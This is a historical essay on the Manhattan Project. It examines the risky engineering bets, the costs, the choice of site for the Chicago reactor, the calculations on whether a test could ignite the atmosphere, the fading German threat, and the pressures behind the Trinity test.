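Gaseous diffusion was a bigger gamble. Workers began the main building, half a mile long, in September 1943, before anyone had made a good enough barrier to put in it. By then Groves had cut the plant's task to partly enriching uranium, and the electromagnetic plant would finish the enrichment. In 1944, when both plants were in trouble, Oppenheimer told him that the Navy was working on a simpler method, thermal diffusion. Groves gave a contractor ninety days to build a plant with 2,142 columns, when the Navy's had 100. The project's leaders realised only late in the war that each method worked best at a different level of enrichment and that the output of one could feed the next.

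DuPont moved a little more carefully with plutonium and wanted a small test plant at Oak Ridge before the full one at Hanford. Even so, the project committed to Hanford before anyone had measured whether each splitting plutonium nucleus releases enough neutrons for a bomb. Physicists at Los Alamos did so in July 1943, using an almost invisible speck of plutonium. According to the *Technical Review*, the favourable result justified the earlier commitment.

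If these bets had failed, the country would have lost money, materials and labour that other war work needed. Most of them put few people outside the project in danger. They also do not show how much of the haste came from fear of Germany, because the wish to finish before the war ended was another reason to skip the pilot plants.

### The bill

Ord counts $1.83 billion in spending up to August 1945, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. Roughly two thirds went to building the plants and one third to running them. He gives two conflicting figures for the project's peak share of the American economy. In one passage he gives it as "about a two-thousandth" of output, or 0.05 per cent, and in another as about 0.4 per cent in 1944, which is eight times as much.

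The higher figure fits his other numbers. He puts the whole programme at 0.75 per cent of one year's output and says that 51 per cent of the money was spent in 1944, which gives 0.38 per cent. The lower figure may come from dividing one month's spending by a full year's output. An average month in 1944 cost about $78 million, or roughly one three-thousandth of annual output, and the busiest month would have been closer to one two-thousandth. Gosling's higher total of $2.2 billion would raise the programme's cost to about 0.9 per cent of a year's output.

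The workforce peaked at 125,000, almost one American in a thousand. Poor working conditions drove many people to leave, so the total number who worked on the project was higher. Ord cites Wellerstein's estimate of about 500,000.

Few of the project's workers knew what they were making. Gosling calls the secrecy "a blessing in disguise" for Groves because it let him make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics, as long as the White House supported him. Secrecy also meant that no newspaper and hardly anyone in Congress could question the risks he took.

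### A reactor in the middle of Chicago

Fermi's first reactor was a stack of graphite blocks with lumps of uranium set among them. Compton had found a site for it in the Argonne forest, which Argonne National Laboratory places nearly 30 miles south-west of Chicago. In the autumn of 1942 the project's scientific committee agreed that the forest would be safer than a populous area. After construction there ran into difficulties, Compton decided to build the reactor in a disused court under the stands of the University of Chicago's football ground, Stagg Field.

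Compton told neither the committee nor Groves about his choice. When committee members found out in November, they worried about an uncontrolled chain reaction in a crowded city. Groves, Lawrence, Oppenheimer and other scientists then spent several days reviewing the plan and concluded that it was sound and posed little danger. The review was serious, but it came after Compton had decided, and the reviewers all belonged to the project that needed the reactor.

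Compton also kept the plan from the university's president, Robert Maynard Hutchins. The University of Chicago's *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction* quotes his explanation from his memoir. He knew that protocol required him to ask his superior. But Hutchins was a lawyer and, Compton thought, "in no position to make an independent judgment of the hazards involved". By that standard, no one without training in nuclear physics could have refused. Hutchins may have had "some vague notion" of the work, according to WBEZ's *Did City Officials Know About The Manhattan Project’s Work In Chicago?*

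Compton had a good technical reason for confidence. Fermi had calculated, and Compton had checked, that the reaction would take some minutes to double in power, which would give the operators time to respond. The reaction would grow this slowly because a small share of the neutrons from fission emerges seconds late, and a reactor that is only just self-sustaining cannot keep its reaction going without them.

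They also had several ways to stop it:

- Strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, sat in slots in the stack. Smyth notes that any one of them was enough to prevent a self-sustaining reaction. During construction the team took them out once a day to see how close the reactor was to starting.
- On the day itself, the physicist George Weil moved the last control rod by hand and could push it back in.
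- An automatic rod would drop in if the reaction reached a set level.
- Norman Hilberry, Compton's assistant, stood on a balcony with an axe, ready to cut a rope that held up an emergency rod, as OSTI recounts.
- Three graduate students waited above the reactor with buckets of cadmium solution. Los Alamos National Laboratory reports that people called them the suicide squad.

The team ran the reactor at half a watt on 2 December and raised it to 200 watts ten days later. These precautions took almost no time, so the team kept them despite the hurry. The hurry did affect the choice of site and who had a say in it.

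Using the city site seems to have gained the project little. By 2 December, a review committee had already endorsed the plutonium work and Groves had told DuPont to begin. A demonstration in the forest some weeks later would have made that decision more uncomfortable, but probably would not have delayed it.

### Teller's question about the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer led a small group of theorists at Berkeley who were studying a possible hydrogen bomb. The heat of a fission bomb would set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in a tank of deuterium (heavy hydrogen). Teller asked what that heat would do to the air. Hans Bethe, who later ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described the scene in a 1991 interview with Horgan, published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

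Air is mostly nitrogen. When two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough, they rearrange into other nuclei and release energy. If that energy made the neighbouring air hot enough to react too, the reaction might spread around the world. The hydrogen in seawater raised a similar worry.

Oppenheimer took a train to see Compton, who was on holiday by a lake in Michigan. The science writer Philip Ball, in Nautilus, dates the trip to July 1943 and says Oppenheimer left from Los Alamos. Bethe remembered it as 1942, and *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) gives the same year. The earlier date is more likely, because the question came up in the Berkeley group, before Los Alamos existed.

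Compton later wrote that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. If he meant it, he would have let Germany win the race rather than take that risk, but he never had to choose. In his memoir he recalled that he and Oppenheimer agreed that further experiments were needed to confirm that the air could not catch fire. The rest of the project continued in the meantime.

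Bethe worked on the problem while Oppenheimer was away. He found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation and decided that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely". By Bethe's account, Teller soon agreed, and Oppenheimer did too when he returned. Bethe said in 1982 that he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute" and would not have bothered to go to Michigan.

### Why the fire would go out

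Burning air can spread only if fusion heats it faster than it cools. Several things make this very difficult:

1. Nitrogen nuclei all carry a positive charge, so they repel one another. A nuclear fireball heats the air to a few million degrees, at which very few nuclei move fast enough to fuse.
2. When two do fuse, the energy comes out as fast-moving fragments, which heat the nuclei around them.
3. The hot nuclei pass energy on to electrons. As the electrons swerve past nuclei, they give off X-rays.
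4. Air lets most of these X-rays through, so they carry the energy far away and leave the next layer of air too cool to ignite.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set this out in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602. They compared the two rates in a single number:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

If a patch of air loses 200 units of energy for every 100 it produces, its safety factor is 2 and it cools down. The air can ignite only if the factor is below 1.

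Where they lacked data, the three physicists assumed the most dangerous case. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei react about as readily as their physical size allows, and that each reaction releases the greatest possible energy, 17.7 million electronvolts. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, although the margin shrank as the air grew hotter.

According to the abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, reaching the temperatures at which the safety margin was thin would take bombs far larger than those under consideration, with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Even then, in such a large ball of hot air, the escaping radiation would collide with fast electrons and carry away some of their energy too. This process is called Compton scattering, after the same Arthur Compton, who was the leading expert on it.

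LA-602 is dated 1946, a year after the first bomb test, so nobody could have used the finished report to approve the test, but the main calculations were older. Bethe made his in 1942, and he recalled that Konopinski's much better ones at Los Alamos made the answer "absolutely clear" before the test. In an official history written in 1947, the philosopher David Hawkins also described the calculations as having settled the matter, by "science and common sense".

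When the first bomb exploded, nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, and Wiescher and Langanke conclude that the scientists could not yet call ignition of the atmosphere impossible. LA-602 ended by calling further work highly desirable because its argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In the early 1950s, with much bigger bombs in development, Oak Ridge built an accelerator to make the measurements. For security reasons, nobody directly told the experimenters what the measurements were for. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed, so the real safety margin was wider.

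### "Three in a million"

Many retellings say that Compton set a limit on the risk he would accept. The limit comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth were more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

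Later versions changed Buck's account. Horgan reports the odds as slightly less than one in three million, which is about a ninth of Buck's figure and looks like an accidental reversal of his words. In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the scientists had found a probability of three in a million. Bethe replied that no such probability had ever existed, because ignition was "simply impossible", and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton.

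Two things cast doubt on Buck's account. Ball noticed that many of Compton's remarks in the article repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and he wonders how much of the interview took place. The number also has no obvious basis in the physics, because LA-602 compares two rates of energy flow, which gives a margin of safety rather than a probability of disaster.

Bethe was not a neutral witness either. He told Horgan that Compton never considered the question settled, because Compton had seen neither Bethe's calculations nor Konopinski's. If so, Compton might have talked about odds that no calculation had produced. He may have named a limit, but three in a million is not a reliable figure for the project's estimate of the risk.

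The figure still helps show what such a limit would mean. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1942, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all equals about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone who would have been born later. A wartime commander might accept that many deaths in a battle, but most of the people at risk here lived outside the United States, and none of them had been asked to accept the risk.

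### Was the check good enough?

*Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*, an essay written partly in reply to Ord, calls the episode an admirable example of care during a wartime race. Some of the best physicists of their generation took a frightening idea seriously, did the calculations and went over them together. Ord agrees that some teams would have dismissed the idea, but he objects to the conditions in which the physicists checked it.

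The work was secret, so no outsider reviewed it. The scientists also wanted the bomb for their country, which gave them a motive to find it safe. Ord doubts that a handful of people in one nation had the right to decide for everyone else that the check was thorough enough. He suggests that the project could have appointed a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead and a separate group to solve the problem from scratch, both working in secret.

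Ord also worries that the calculation might have been wrong. In 1954, Los Alamos scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield 5 megatons. They assumed that lithium-7, one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb, would contribute nothing. It contributed more than the other kind, and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force, spreading radiation over a much larger area than planned. Ord points out that these scientists had spent longer on their calculation and knew more about fusion than Teller's group had in 1942.

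Even a small chance of error in a calculation can matter more than the risk it calculates. Suppose physicists prove that ignition is impossible, but there is a 1 per cent chance that their proof contains a serious mistake. If it does, suppose the chance of ignition is one in a thousand. The total risk is then 0.01 × 0.001, or ten in a million, more than three times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. These numbers are invented, but they show why Ord wants the chance of a major error to be below 1 per cent.

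Bethe's side has a good answer on the physics. The Castle Bravo team needed an accurate prediction, and one wrong assumption spoiled it. The ignition calculation only had to show that losses exceeded gains, and the physicists who made it deliberately exaggerated the gains. The margin was thin only at temperatures far above those of a real fireball, so a factor-of-three error like Castle Bravo's would not have made the first test dangerous. When Dudley's article led the US government to ask for a new assessment, Roger Batzel, director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, also called ignition "completely impossible", even for bombs of unrealistic size.

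The analysis could still have overlooked a reaction. Wiescher and Langanke point to one that LA-602 left out, in which neutrons from the bomb turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. This reaction could not have set the air on fire, but by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere.

The physicists reached the right answer by a wide margin, but their procedure was weaker than their physics. If Bethe remembered correctly, Compton, the senior physicist Oppenheimer had travelled to consult, never saw the calculations that were supposed to reassure him. Secrecy seems to have done more harm here than haste. A second team of theorists would have delayed the project very little, and nearly three years passed between Teller's question and the first test. Measuring the reaction would have been harder, since it eventually took a purpose-built accelerator.

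Ord also notes that a German bomb test would have been just as likely to ignite the air as an American one. Finishing first therefore offered no protection against this danger. If Teller had been right, the Americans would have needed to warn the German scientists from whom they were hiding their work.

### The radiological scare of 1943

After the Chicago reactor worked, American scientists saw that reactors could produce large amounts of highly radioactive material, which an enemy might use as a poison. They knew very little about the German programme. They rightly feared that it had started before theirs, but they also feared, wrongly, that it might have had a working reactor for years. A reactor running that long could have let Germany stockpile enough radioactive material to contaminate Allied food supplies, even without a bomb.

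By mid-1943, some of the leading scientists were frightened enough to begin theoretical work on such a weapon themselves. They stopped after further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to use one. Ord treats the episode as evidence that ignorance about a rival can speed up dangerous work.

The idea predated the scare. In May 1941 Compton's review committee had listed radioactive material to drop on an enemy as one of the uses of uranium research, and thought it might be ready by 1943. As with Compton's warning of June 1942, the Americans assumed that the Germans had already done what they believed they could do themselves. The success of the American reactor made the threat seem more real, although it gave them no evidence about Germany's progress.

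Better information would have calmed the Americans in 1943, but Ord doubts that openness would always have made the race safer. He thinks that if German leaders had known in 1942 how much progress the Americans were making, they would very likely have expanded their own programme instead of letting it shrink.

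## 1943 to 1945: the German threat fades and the work continues

In the summer of 1943 the leaders of the American project still thought Germany might be ahead. The Military Policy Committee, the small group of officers and science administrators that oversaw Groves, warned in a report of 21 August that Germany might have a usable bomb first if the war dragged on. The United States might then have to "stand the first punishing blows" before it could reply. Wellerstein notes that Bush gave Roosevelt the same warning that month. A few weeks later Groves agreed to keep some theorists working on the hydrogen bomb, mainly because he knew the Germans were interested in heavy water, which contains the deuterium such a bomb would need.

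In late 1943 Groves appointed an intelligence group to find out what atomic work Germany was doing. Over the next year and a half the Allies grew steadily more certain that there was no German bomb, but the American project never slowed in response.

### The British find no German bomb project

The British had far better sources in Germany and in neutral countries than the Americans did. One was Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist who spied for Britain while working for the scientific publisher Springer. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. Wellerstein explains that the British could follow Heisenberg's movements more easily than they would have expected if he were leading a secret weapons project. They also saw no sign of factories large enough to produce a bomb during the war.

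They passed this on to the Americans. Groves answered on 17 January 1944 in a memo to Field Marshal John Dill, Britain's senior military representative in Washington. He agreed that Germany was unlikely to use an atomic weapon, but he called the British evidence "indirect and negative" and said he could not accept the conclusion as final. Agents kept reporting that Germany had enough raw material, and German scientists had taken an early interest in the problem. Groves wanted both facts "explained away" before he would disregard the threat.

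Neither fact was good evidence of a bomb project. Germany had a small reactor programme, which would also have had uranium and physicists who had started early. But Groves had put the burden of proof on those who said that there was no bomb, and they could hardly meet it, because an agent who found no factory might have looked in the wrong place. False alarms made this harder. In April 1945, Groves wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that reports of an imminent German atomic bomb had been coming out of neutral countries since 1941.

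Groves did have one good way to judge what Germany could be hiding, which was to look at his own enormous project. Wellerstein remarks that anyone who had seen how large and detectable the American effort had become would have had to credit the Germans with miracles to believe they were hiding one like it. In 1942 Compton had frightened himself by assuming that the Germans knew what the Americans knew. Two years later the same kind of comparison should have been reassuring, because a German project with the same needs as the American one would have been very hard to miss.

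### Stimson puts the race in the past tense

In February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson briefed a few leading members of Congress on the project and told them that "we are probably in a race with the enemy." When he briefed some of the same men in June, he said that the United States had been in a serious race with Germany early in the effort, and that the Germans had probably been ahead at the beginning. Bush, who was also there, noted that in his view heavy bombing of German industry had probably left the Americans well ahead.

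Wellerstein reads the change of tense as a sign that Stimson was now using the German threat to justify the project's past work rather than its current work. This is probably right, but Stimson needed Congress to support more funding, and in February he described a probable race about a month after Groves had privately called a German weapon unlikely. His words are therefore better evidence of what he thought would persuade Congress than of how worried he was. The June briefing is more informative than the February one because by then he no longer relied on a present danger, even when asking for support.

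### The Alsos mission

The Allies could settle the question only by sending investigators. Alsos, a mission of scientists and intelligence officers, followed the invading armies into Europe, where it seized papers and equipment and eventually captured German scientists. Its name is Greek for "grove", a reference to General Groves. Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born American physicist, was the mission's scientific head.

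In late November 1944 Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and would not have one "in a reasonable time". His team had read captured documents, inspected laboratories, questioned scientists and tested river water for radioactivity, since a large reactor cooled by a river would leave traces in the water. Late in 1944 American intelligence also sent Moe Berg, a former baseball player, to hear Heisenberg lecture in Zurich. Berg carried a gun and had to judge for himself whether Heisenberg was building a bomb. He decided that Heisenberg was not, but Wellerstein doubts that Berg's impression alone would have satisfied Groves.

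Goudsmit wanted further confirmation. In the spring of 1945 Allied troops reached Haigerloch, in south-west Germany, where Heisenberg's team had been trying to complete a small reactor from cubes of natural uranium and heavy water. The Allies dismantled the reactor and detained the leading scientists, which removed any remaining doubt.

Historians differ on when Groves became convinced that the German threat had faded. Wellerstein thinks he wasn't convinced until the Allies had seized all the German material and scientists. Groves's biographer Stan Norris puts it at the end of November or beginning of December 1944. Even Wellerstein's later date was months before the first bomb was ready.

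### Who gained from doubt

Uncertainty about a German bomb was useful to Groves. Wellerstein argues that such a bomb, even very late in the war, was so unacceptable that the mere possibility could justify almost anything. The uncertainty also helped Groves keep his staff. According to Norris, he tried to limit how many scientists heard the news from Alsos so that they would keep working, though Goudsmit probably told some of them when he came home. The energy researcher Arjun Makhijani, who interviewed surviving project scientists in 1995, writes that Groves used the fear of a German bomb over the years to drive his team.

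This doesn't mean that Groves invented his doubts. It was his job to avoid being surprised, and if he had wrongly dismissed a German bomb, London might have been attacked with one. A careful officer with no stake in the project's success might have written much the same memo in January 1944. Groves's actions after the doubt had gone are better evidence of how much it had mattered to him.

### "The race element"

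On 27 March 1945, six weeks before Germany surrendered, the Under Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, asked Groves whether there was any sign of "anyone flinching" from using the bomb. Groves replied that he had heard no such rumours, and that holding back would make a complete mess of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised or even permitted the work. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes Groves's record of the conversation, using a declassified copy from the National Archives that the researcher Gene Dannen supplied.

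Groves then noted that he and Patterson agreed Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture" but not "the necessity for going ahead". The two officials separated race pressure from their other reasons for continuing and decided that those were enough. Apart from the remark about reputations, the passage does not list the other reasons, and it is Groves's account of what Patterson agreed to.

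In extracts from his memoir reprinted by the blog Isegoria, Groves dates the first serious mention of not using the bomb to after Germany's surrender, and he names Patterson as the man who raised it. But Patterson had already asked while German armies were still fighting, so either he asked twice or Groves dated the conversation too late. The later date makes the question look like a natural response to victory in Europe.

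In his memoir, Groves conceded that people often explained the bomb by the need to have it before Hitler, but he said the decision to make an all-out effort had rested on using it to end the war. This understates the fear of a German bomb. In a March 1942 memo, Bush told Roosevelt how serious it would be if the enemy succeeded first, and that June Compton warned about German bombs. But Bush's memo also said that a successful bomb might decide the war, so Groves was citing a real early motive, the one that still applied after the German threat faded.

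### Japan as a target in 1943

Some planners had been thinking about Japan long before Germany was defeated. On 5 May 1943 the Military Policy Committee discussed where to use the first bomb. The general view was that the best target would be a concentration of the Japanese fleet at Truk, an island base in the Pacific. General Wilhelm Styer suggested Tokyo. Others answered that the target should be somewhere the bomb would sink in water deep enough to make it hard to recover if it failed to explode. The committee preferred Japan because the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn anything from a dud.

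The committee therefore turned away from Germany as a target partly because it believed that Germany was a rival and did not want to risk giving German physicists a working design. Makhijani calls the discussion a blue-sky exercise, since nobody could know how important Truk or the Japanese fleet would be by the time a bomb was ready. He still finds it revealing because he could find no comparable discussion of a German target, let alone a plan for one, even though a report that August suggested a bomb might be ready by autumn 1944.

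Later choices also suggested that the target was Japan. In the second half of 1943 the project chose the American B-29 to carry the bomb, an aircraft that the Army Air Forces never meant to use in Europe. The official historians Hewlett and Anderson took this as a sign that Japan was already the target. The choice is suggestive but not conclusive, since the head of the air force insisted on an American aircraft, and Groves kept British Lancasters, which could also have carried the bomb, in reserve. In September 1944 Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan "after mature consideration", and did not mention Germany. In April 1945 Groves told Stimson that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan".

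"Always" was an exaggeration. Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop* reports Groves's later story that on 30 December 1944, during the German offensive in the Ardennes, Roosevelt told him he was willing to use the bomb on Germany. Groves said he promised it could be done. The promise had little practical value, because the progress report Groves took to that meeting put the first uranium bomb about eight months away. But if Groves remembered the conversation correctly, Roosevelt had not ruled Germany out.

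Most of the scientists knew nothing of these discussions. When Makhijani showed Hans Bethe what the committee had said in 1943, Bethe was "amazed". He had believed that Germany was the first target until it surrendered. Glenn Seaborg, who led the team that first isolated plutonium, had thought so too. Bush had already told Roosevelt in June 1943 that the emphasis of the programme would shift if they had Japan in mind. The United States would want a bomb for use against Japan for as long as Japan fought on, whatever happened in Germany.

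### Joseph Rotblat leaves

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos in early 1944 with the British delegation. He had joined the work because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. When he saw how much effort the Americans needed to build the bomb, he began to doubt that Germany could build one first. He told an interviewer in 1998 that he had nevertheless stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. Towards the end of 1944 James Chadwick, the head of the British delegation, told him of an intelligence report that Germany was not working on a bomb. A few days later Rotblat asked to leave, and on Christmas Eve he sailed for Britain.

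*Rotblat Account* gives a further reason. In March 1944 Groves came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was living, and said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but he felt that this purpose betrayed an ally whose soldiers were dying by the thousands every day fighting Germany. His talks with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who feared a nuclear arms race after the war, added to his unease.

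Historians have found this story to be more complicated. Rotblat first published it in 1985, forty years after the events, warning that he had left out personal matters that were not unimportant. *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) summarises the findings of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown. Rotblat's wife was trapped in Poland, and he had refused to take British or American nationality. In December 1944 Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists on the project who wanted to go home to Joliot-Curie, by then a known Communist. Chadwick had reason to simplify matters by removing anyone who was not British from his delegation. Brown concludes that Rotblat was in effect pushed out.

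Security officers also had a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secret of the bomb. He showed that its details were false, but he had broken a rule by meeting a contact in Santa Fe. The intelligence chief insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving, so the official reason he gave was concern for his wife.

The dinner is harder to check. Norris found from Groves's appointment book that Groves visited Los Alamos twice in March 1944, so he could have made the remark. But Rotblat stayed for another eight months, and Norris thinks the news about Germany better explains why he left. Wellerstein finds the remark plausible but a little "too perfect".

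Brown's account and Rotblat's can both be true, since Rotblat may have wanted to leave and officials may have been happy to see him go. His case is therefore weak evidence of how strongly the German news affected even one person. The small number of other departures is more informative. Oppenheimer later put the laboratory's size at almost 4,000 by the spring of 1945, and Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos because Germany had no bomb.

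### Why the others stayed

Rotblat asked himself why colleagues who had also joined because of Germany did not quit when the German threat had gone. From conversations before he left and long afterwards, he gathered several answers:

- **Curiosity.** This was the most common reason. Scientists wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought that the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test.
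- **American lives.** Some accepted that the bomb might bring a quick end to the war with Japan. They meant to take up the question of control when peace came.
- **Careers.** Some agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that leaving would harm their prospects.
- **Indifference.** Most, in Rotblat's view, had no moral scruples about it and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

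Only the second answer involves an enemy, and that enemy had no bomb programme that could compete. However, Rotblat's list is one man's impression rather than a survey, and he was hardly a neutral judge of those who had stayed. The list also leaves out ignorance as a reason for staying. A scientist who had not heard what Alsos had found, and who still expected the bomb to be dropped on Germany, had no reason to reconsider.

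Others never stopped to think about it. Richard Feynman, one of the youngest group leaders at Los Alamos, told the BBC shortly before his death that in the race against the clock he had forgotten to ask himself why he had joined. Byers contrasts Los Alamos with the Chicago laboratory, where scientists had largely solved their main problems and had time to talk about what would follow. The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb* also places most of the early doubts in Chicago, where by early 1945 small groups had begun to question using the bomb. Those discussions led to the Franck Report that June. Groves (1963) gave the same explanation in a less friendly way, telling an interviewer that the Chicago scientists had had time for what he called academic discussions.

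Work at Los Alamos sped up after Germany surrendered. At Oppenheimer's 1954 loyalty hearing, his lawyer asked him whether the tempo had changed after the surrender. According to the transcript in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002), Oppenheimer answered that it had, "but it was upward". He did not think they had ever worked harder at speeding up than between the surrender and the use of the bomb. He said they wanted the bomb to be available if needed and finished before the war was over.

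Groves told the same hearing that he had not sped anything up, because he had been in just as much of a hurry all along. Stimson had ordered him from the beginning to save even a single day wherever he could. The two witnesses may have been describing different things, since Groves's orders could have stayed the same while the people under him worked longer hours. Neither remembered the work slowing when the German threat disappeared.

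Groves also continued to sacrifice quality for speed. Oppenheimer suggested design changes that would have made better use of the scarce plutonium and uranium. Groves rejected them because they might delay the first bombs. The two disagreed about how long the delay would have been, but Groves considered any delay unacceptable.

### The war with Japan

The most obvious reason to continue was that American soldiers were still dying. Groves put the losses at about 250 men a day. If he was right, and if the bomb would end the war, each week of delay would mean about 1,750 more American deaths. Anyone who believed both had a strong reason to hurry, whether or not another country was building a bomb.

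There is still dispute over how far the second belief was true. The Allies planned to invade Japan on 1 November 1945. In June, some American commanders thought blockade and bombing could force a surrender without an invasion. A government survey after the war concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of the year in any case. Oppenheimer testified that the scientists who advised Stimson knew almost nothing about the military situation. They assumed the invasion was inevitable because officials had told them so.

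Byers points out that the November date left some time to try alternatives first, and that people have said little about why the bombs had to be dropped as soon as they were ready rather than a few weeks later. The daily losses partly explain the hurry, but it had also become a habit throughout the organisation, and nobody had asked its leaders to justify it again.

### The money

Groves and Patterson also had to answer for the project's cost. Congress had paid for it largely without knowing what it was, through general War Department funds and closed hearings. On 25 February 1945, Patterson wrote to Stimson of a "growing restlessness and impatience" among members of Congress (*Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, 1945). Their constituents had told them about a mysterious project with 120,000 workers and expensive housing, and about rumours of great waste.

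The most persistent critic was Albert Engel, a Republican on the House subcommittee for military spending. A year earlier Patterson had talked him out of visiting one of the sites. Now Engel said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson and Groves went to see him and two colleagues. Patterson told them that he did not know the nature of the work himself, but that it was the Army's most important and most secret project and that Bush vouched for it. He advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being".

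The War Department told Congress that month that it had spent $1.2 billion. Ord puts the total cost up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion, which would leave about a third still to be spent. Three months after Goudsmit's report, the Army was therefore still asking for large sums, rather than just finishing something it had already paid for.

Officials expected to be investigated if the project failed. Jack Madigan, who worked for Patterson, said that if the project succeeded there would be no investigation, and that if it failed, Congress "won't investigate anything else". On 3 March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed the government's war production office, warned Roosevelt that a failed project would face relentless investigation and criticism. A few months later Byrnes sat on the committee that advised on the bomb. According to his biographer David Robertson, he wanted the bomb used quickly to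 "show results".

The government had spent so much so fast because of the German threat, but the spending itself then created pressure to finish and use the bomb, whatever Germany was doing. Groves wrote in his memoir that the government became more committed to using the bomb as it put more money and effort into it.

It is less clear that this pressure reached the President. Harry Truman, who took office when Roosevelt died on 12 April, had tried to investigate the project as a senator in 1944. But when Groves and Stimson briefed him on 25 April, Groves noted with relief that he "did not show any concern" about the spending. Anders (1988), in *The President and the Atomic Bomb*, argues that three years of momentum had left Truman with far fewer choices than Roosevelt had had. Groves later described Truman's role as one of "noninterference", meaning that he did not upset existing plans, and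 Truman could have played that role without sharing the project managers' fear of Congress.

### The Soviet Union

As the German threat faded, some American officials were already turning their attention to the Soviet Union. Rotblat's story about the dinner in March 1944 is the most dramatic evidence of this, but also the least reliable. Records from the time provide better evidence.

The United States and Britain tried to control the world's uranium. In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill set up a joint trust with $25 million to buy it. In September they agreed with the Belgian government to buy a large quantity of ore from the Congo, which had the richest known deposits, and to control the ore there for ten more years. Germany could not have obtained Congolese ore by then, and nobody expected the war to last ten years, so the agreement made sense only as a way to stay ahead of other countries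 after the war.

In April 1945, Groves told Stimson that the United States would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons, and that Soviet diplomats and spies had been trying to learn about the project since early 1943. The Americans were therefore beginning to see the Soviet Union as a rival in atomic weapons before they were quite sure that Germany had never been one.

The bomb might also give the United States leverage over Stalin, even if he had no bomb project of his own. Szilard, who by now opposed using the bomb against Japan, went to see Byrnes in the spring of 1945 to urge international control. He recalled that Byrnes was worried about Soviet power in Poland, Romania and Hungary, and thought that having the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable". The conversation had angered Szilard, and he may not have remembered it exactly. But Stimson too was interested in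 the bomb's effect on relations with Moscow, and asked Oppenheimer and the other scientific advisers whether it offered any hope of making the Russians "less barbarous".

It is hard to say how much this motive mattered. The physicist Patrick Blackett argued soon after the war that the bombing of Japan was above all a successful move in power politics, and Byers tends to agree. Other historians put more emphasis on ending the war. Officials did not have to choose between these aims, since the same bomb on the same day would serve both. The test in New Mexico is the clearest case of diplomacy affecting the schedule.

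### Trinity and the Potsdam conference

The project developed two kinds of bomb. The uranium bomb fired one piece of uranium into another, a method so reliable that Groves did not plan to test it. This method would not work with plutonium, so the plutonium bomb had to use implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of the metal until a chain reaction starts. In August 1944 Groves reported that it would probably be desirable to test an implosion bomb before using one in combat, and Roosevelt approved the report in December.

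Nobody knew how powerful it would be. The estimates that Groves sent to his superiors rose enormously within seven months.

| Date | Estimated force, in tons of TNT |
|---|---|
| 30 December 1944 | 500 |
| 23 April 1945 | 4,000 to 6,000 |
| 18 July 1945, two days after the test | More than 15,000 to 20,000 |

Anders explains that this mattered to Truman because a larger bomb would have greater value in diplomacy. Truman had postponed his conference with Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam, outside Berlin, until the middle of July, and he wanted to know by then whether the bomb worked. The conference opened on 17 July, one day after the test.

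The hurry to test the bomb predated the Potsdam Conference. In April, before anyone had fixed the dates of the meeting, Groves was already planning a test for early July. But when technical problems pushed the test back, the conference limited how long it could be delayed. Oppenheimer later recalled intense pressure to carry it out before the leaders met.

This left little room to wait for good weather. Jack Hubbard, the meteorologist at the site, had preferred other dates because he expected thunderstorms. Storms arrived in the night, and Groves and Oppenheimer postponed the test from 4:00 to 5:30 a.m. Rain could have damaged the electrical equipment and washed radioactive dust out of the cloud onto people nearby. A change of wind could have carried the cloud over a town.

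By then the physicists had stopped worrying about igniting the atmosphere, but some fallout was certain. The Army sent out men with radiation meters to follow the cloud and kept soldiers and vehicles ready to evacuate people if the readings rose too high. The Army evacuated nobody, and it had not warned local people because it wanted to protect the secret. The heaviest fallout landed on ranch land about twenty miles to the north-east, where cattle later developed burns on their backs.

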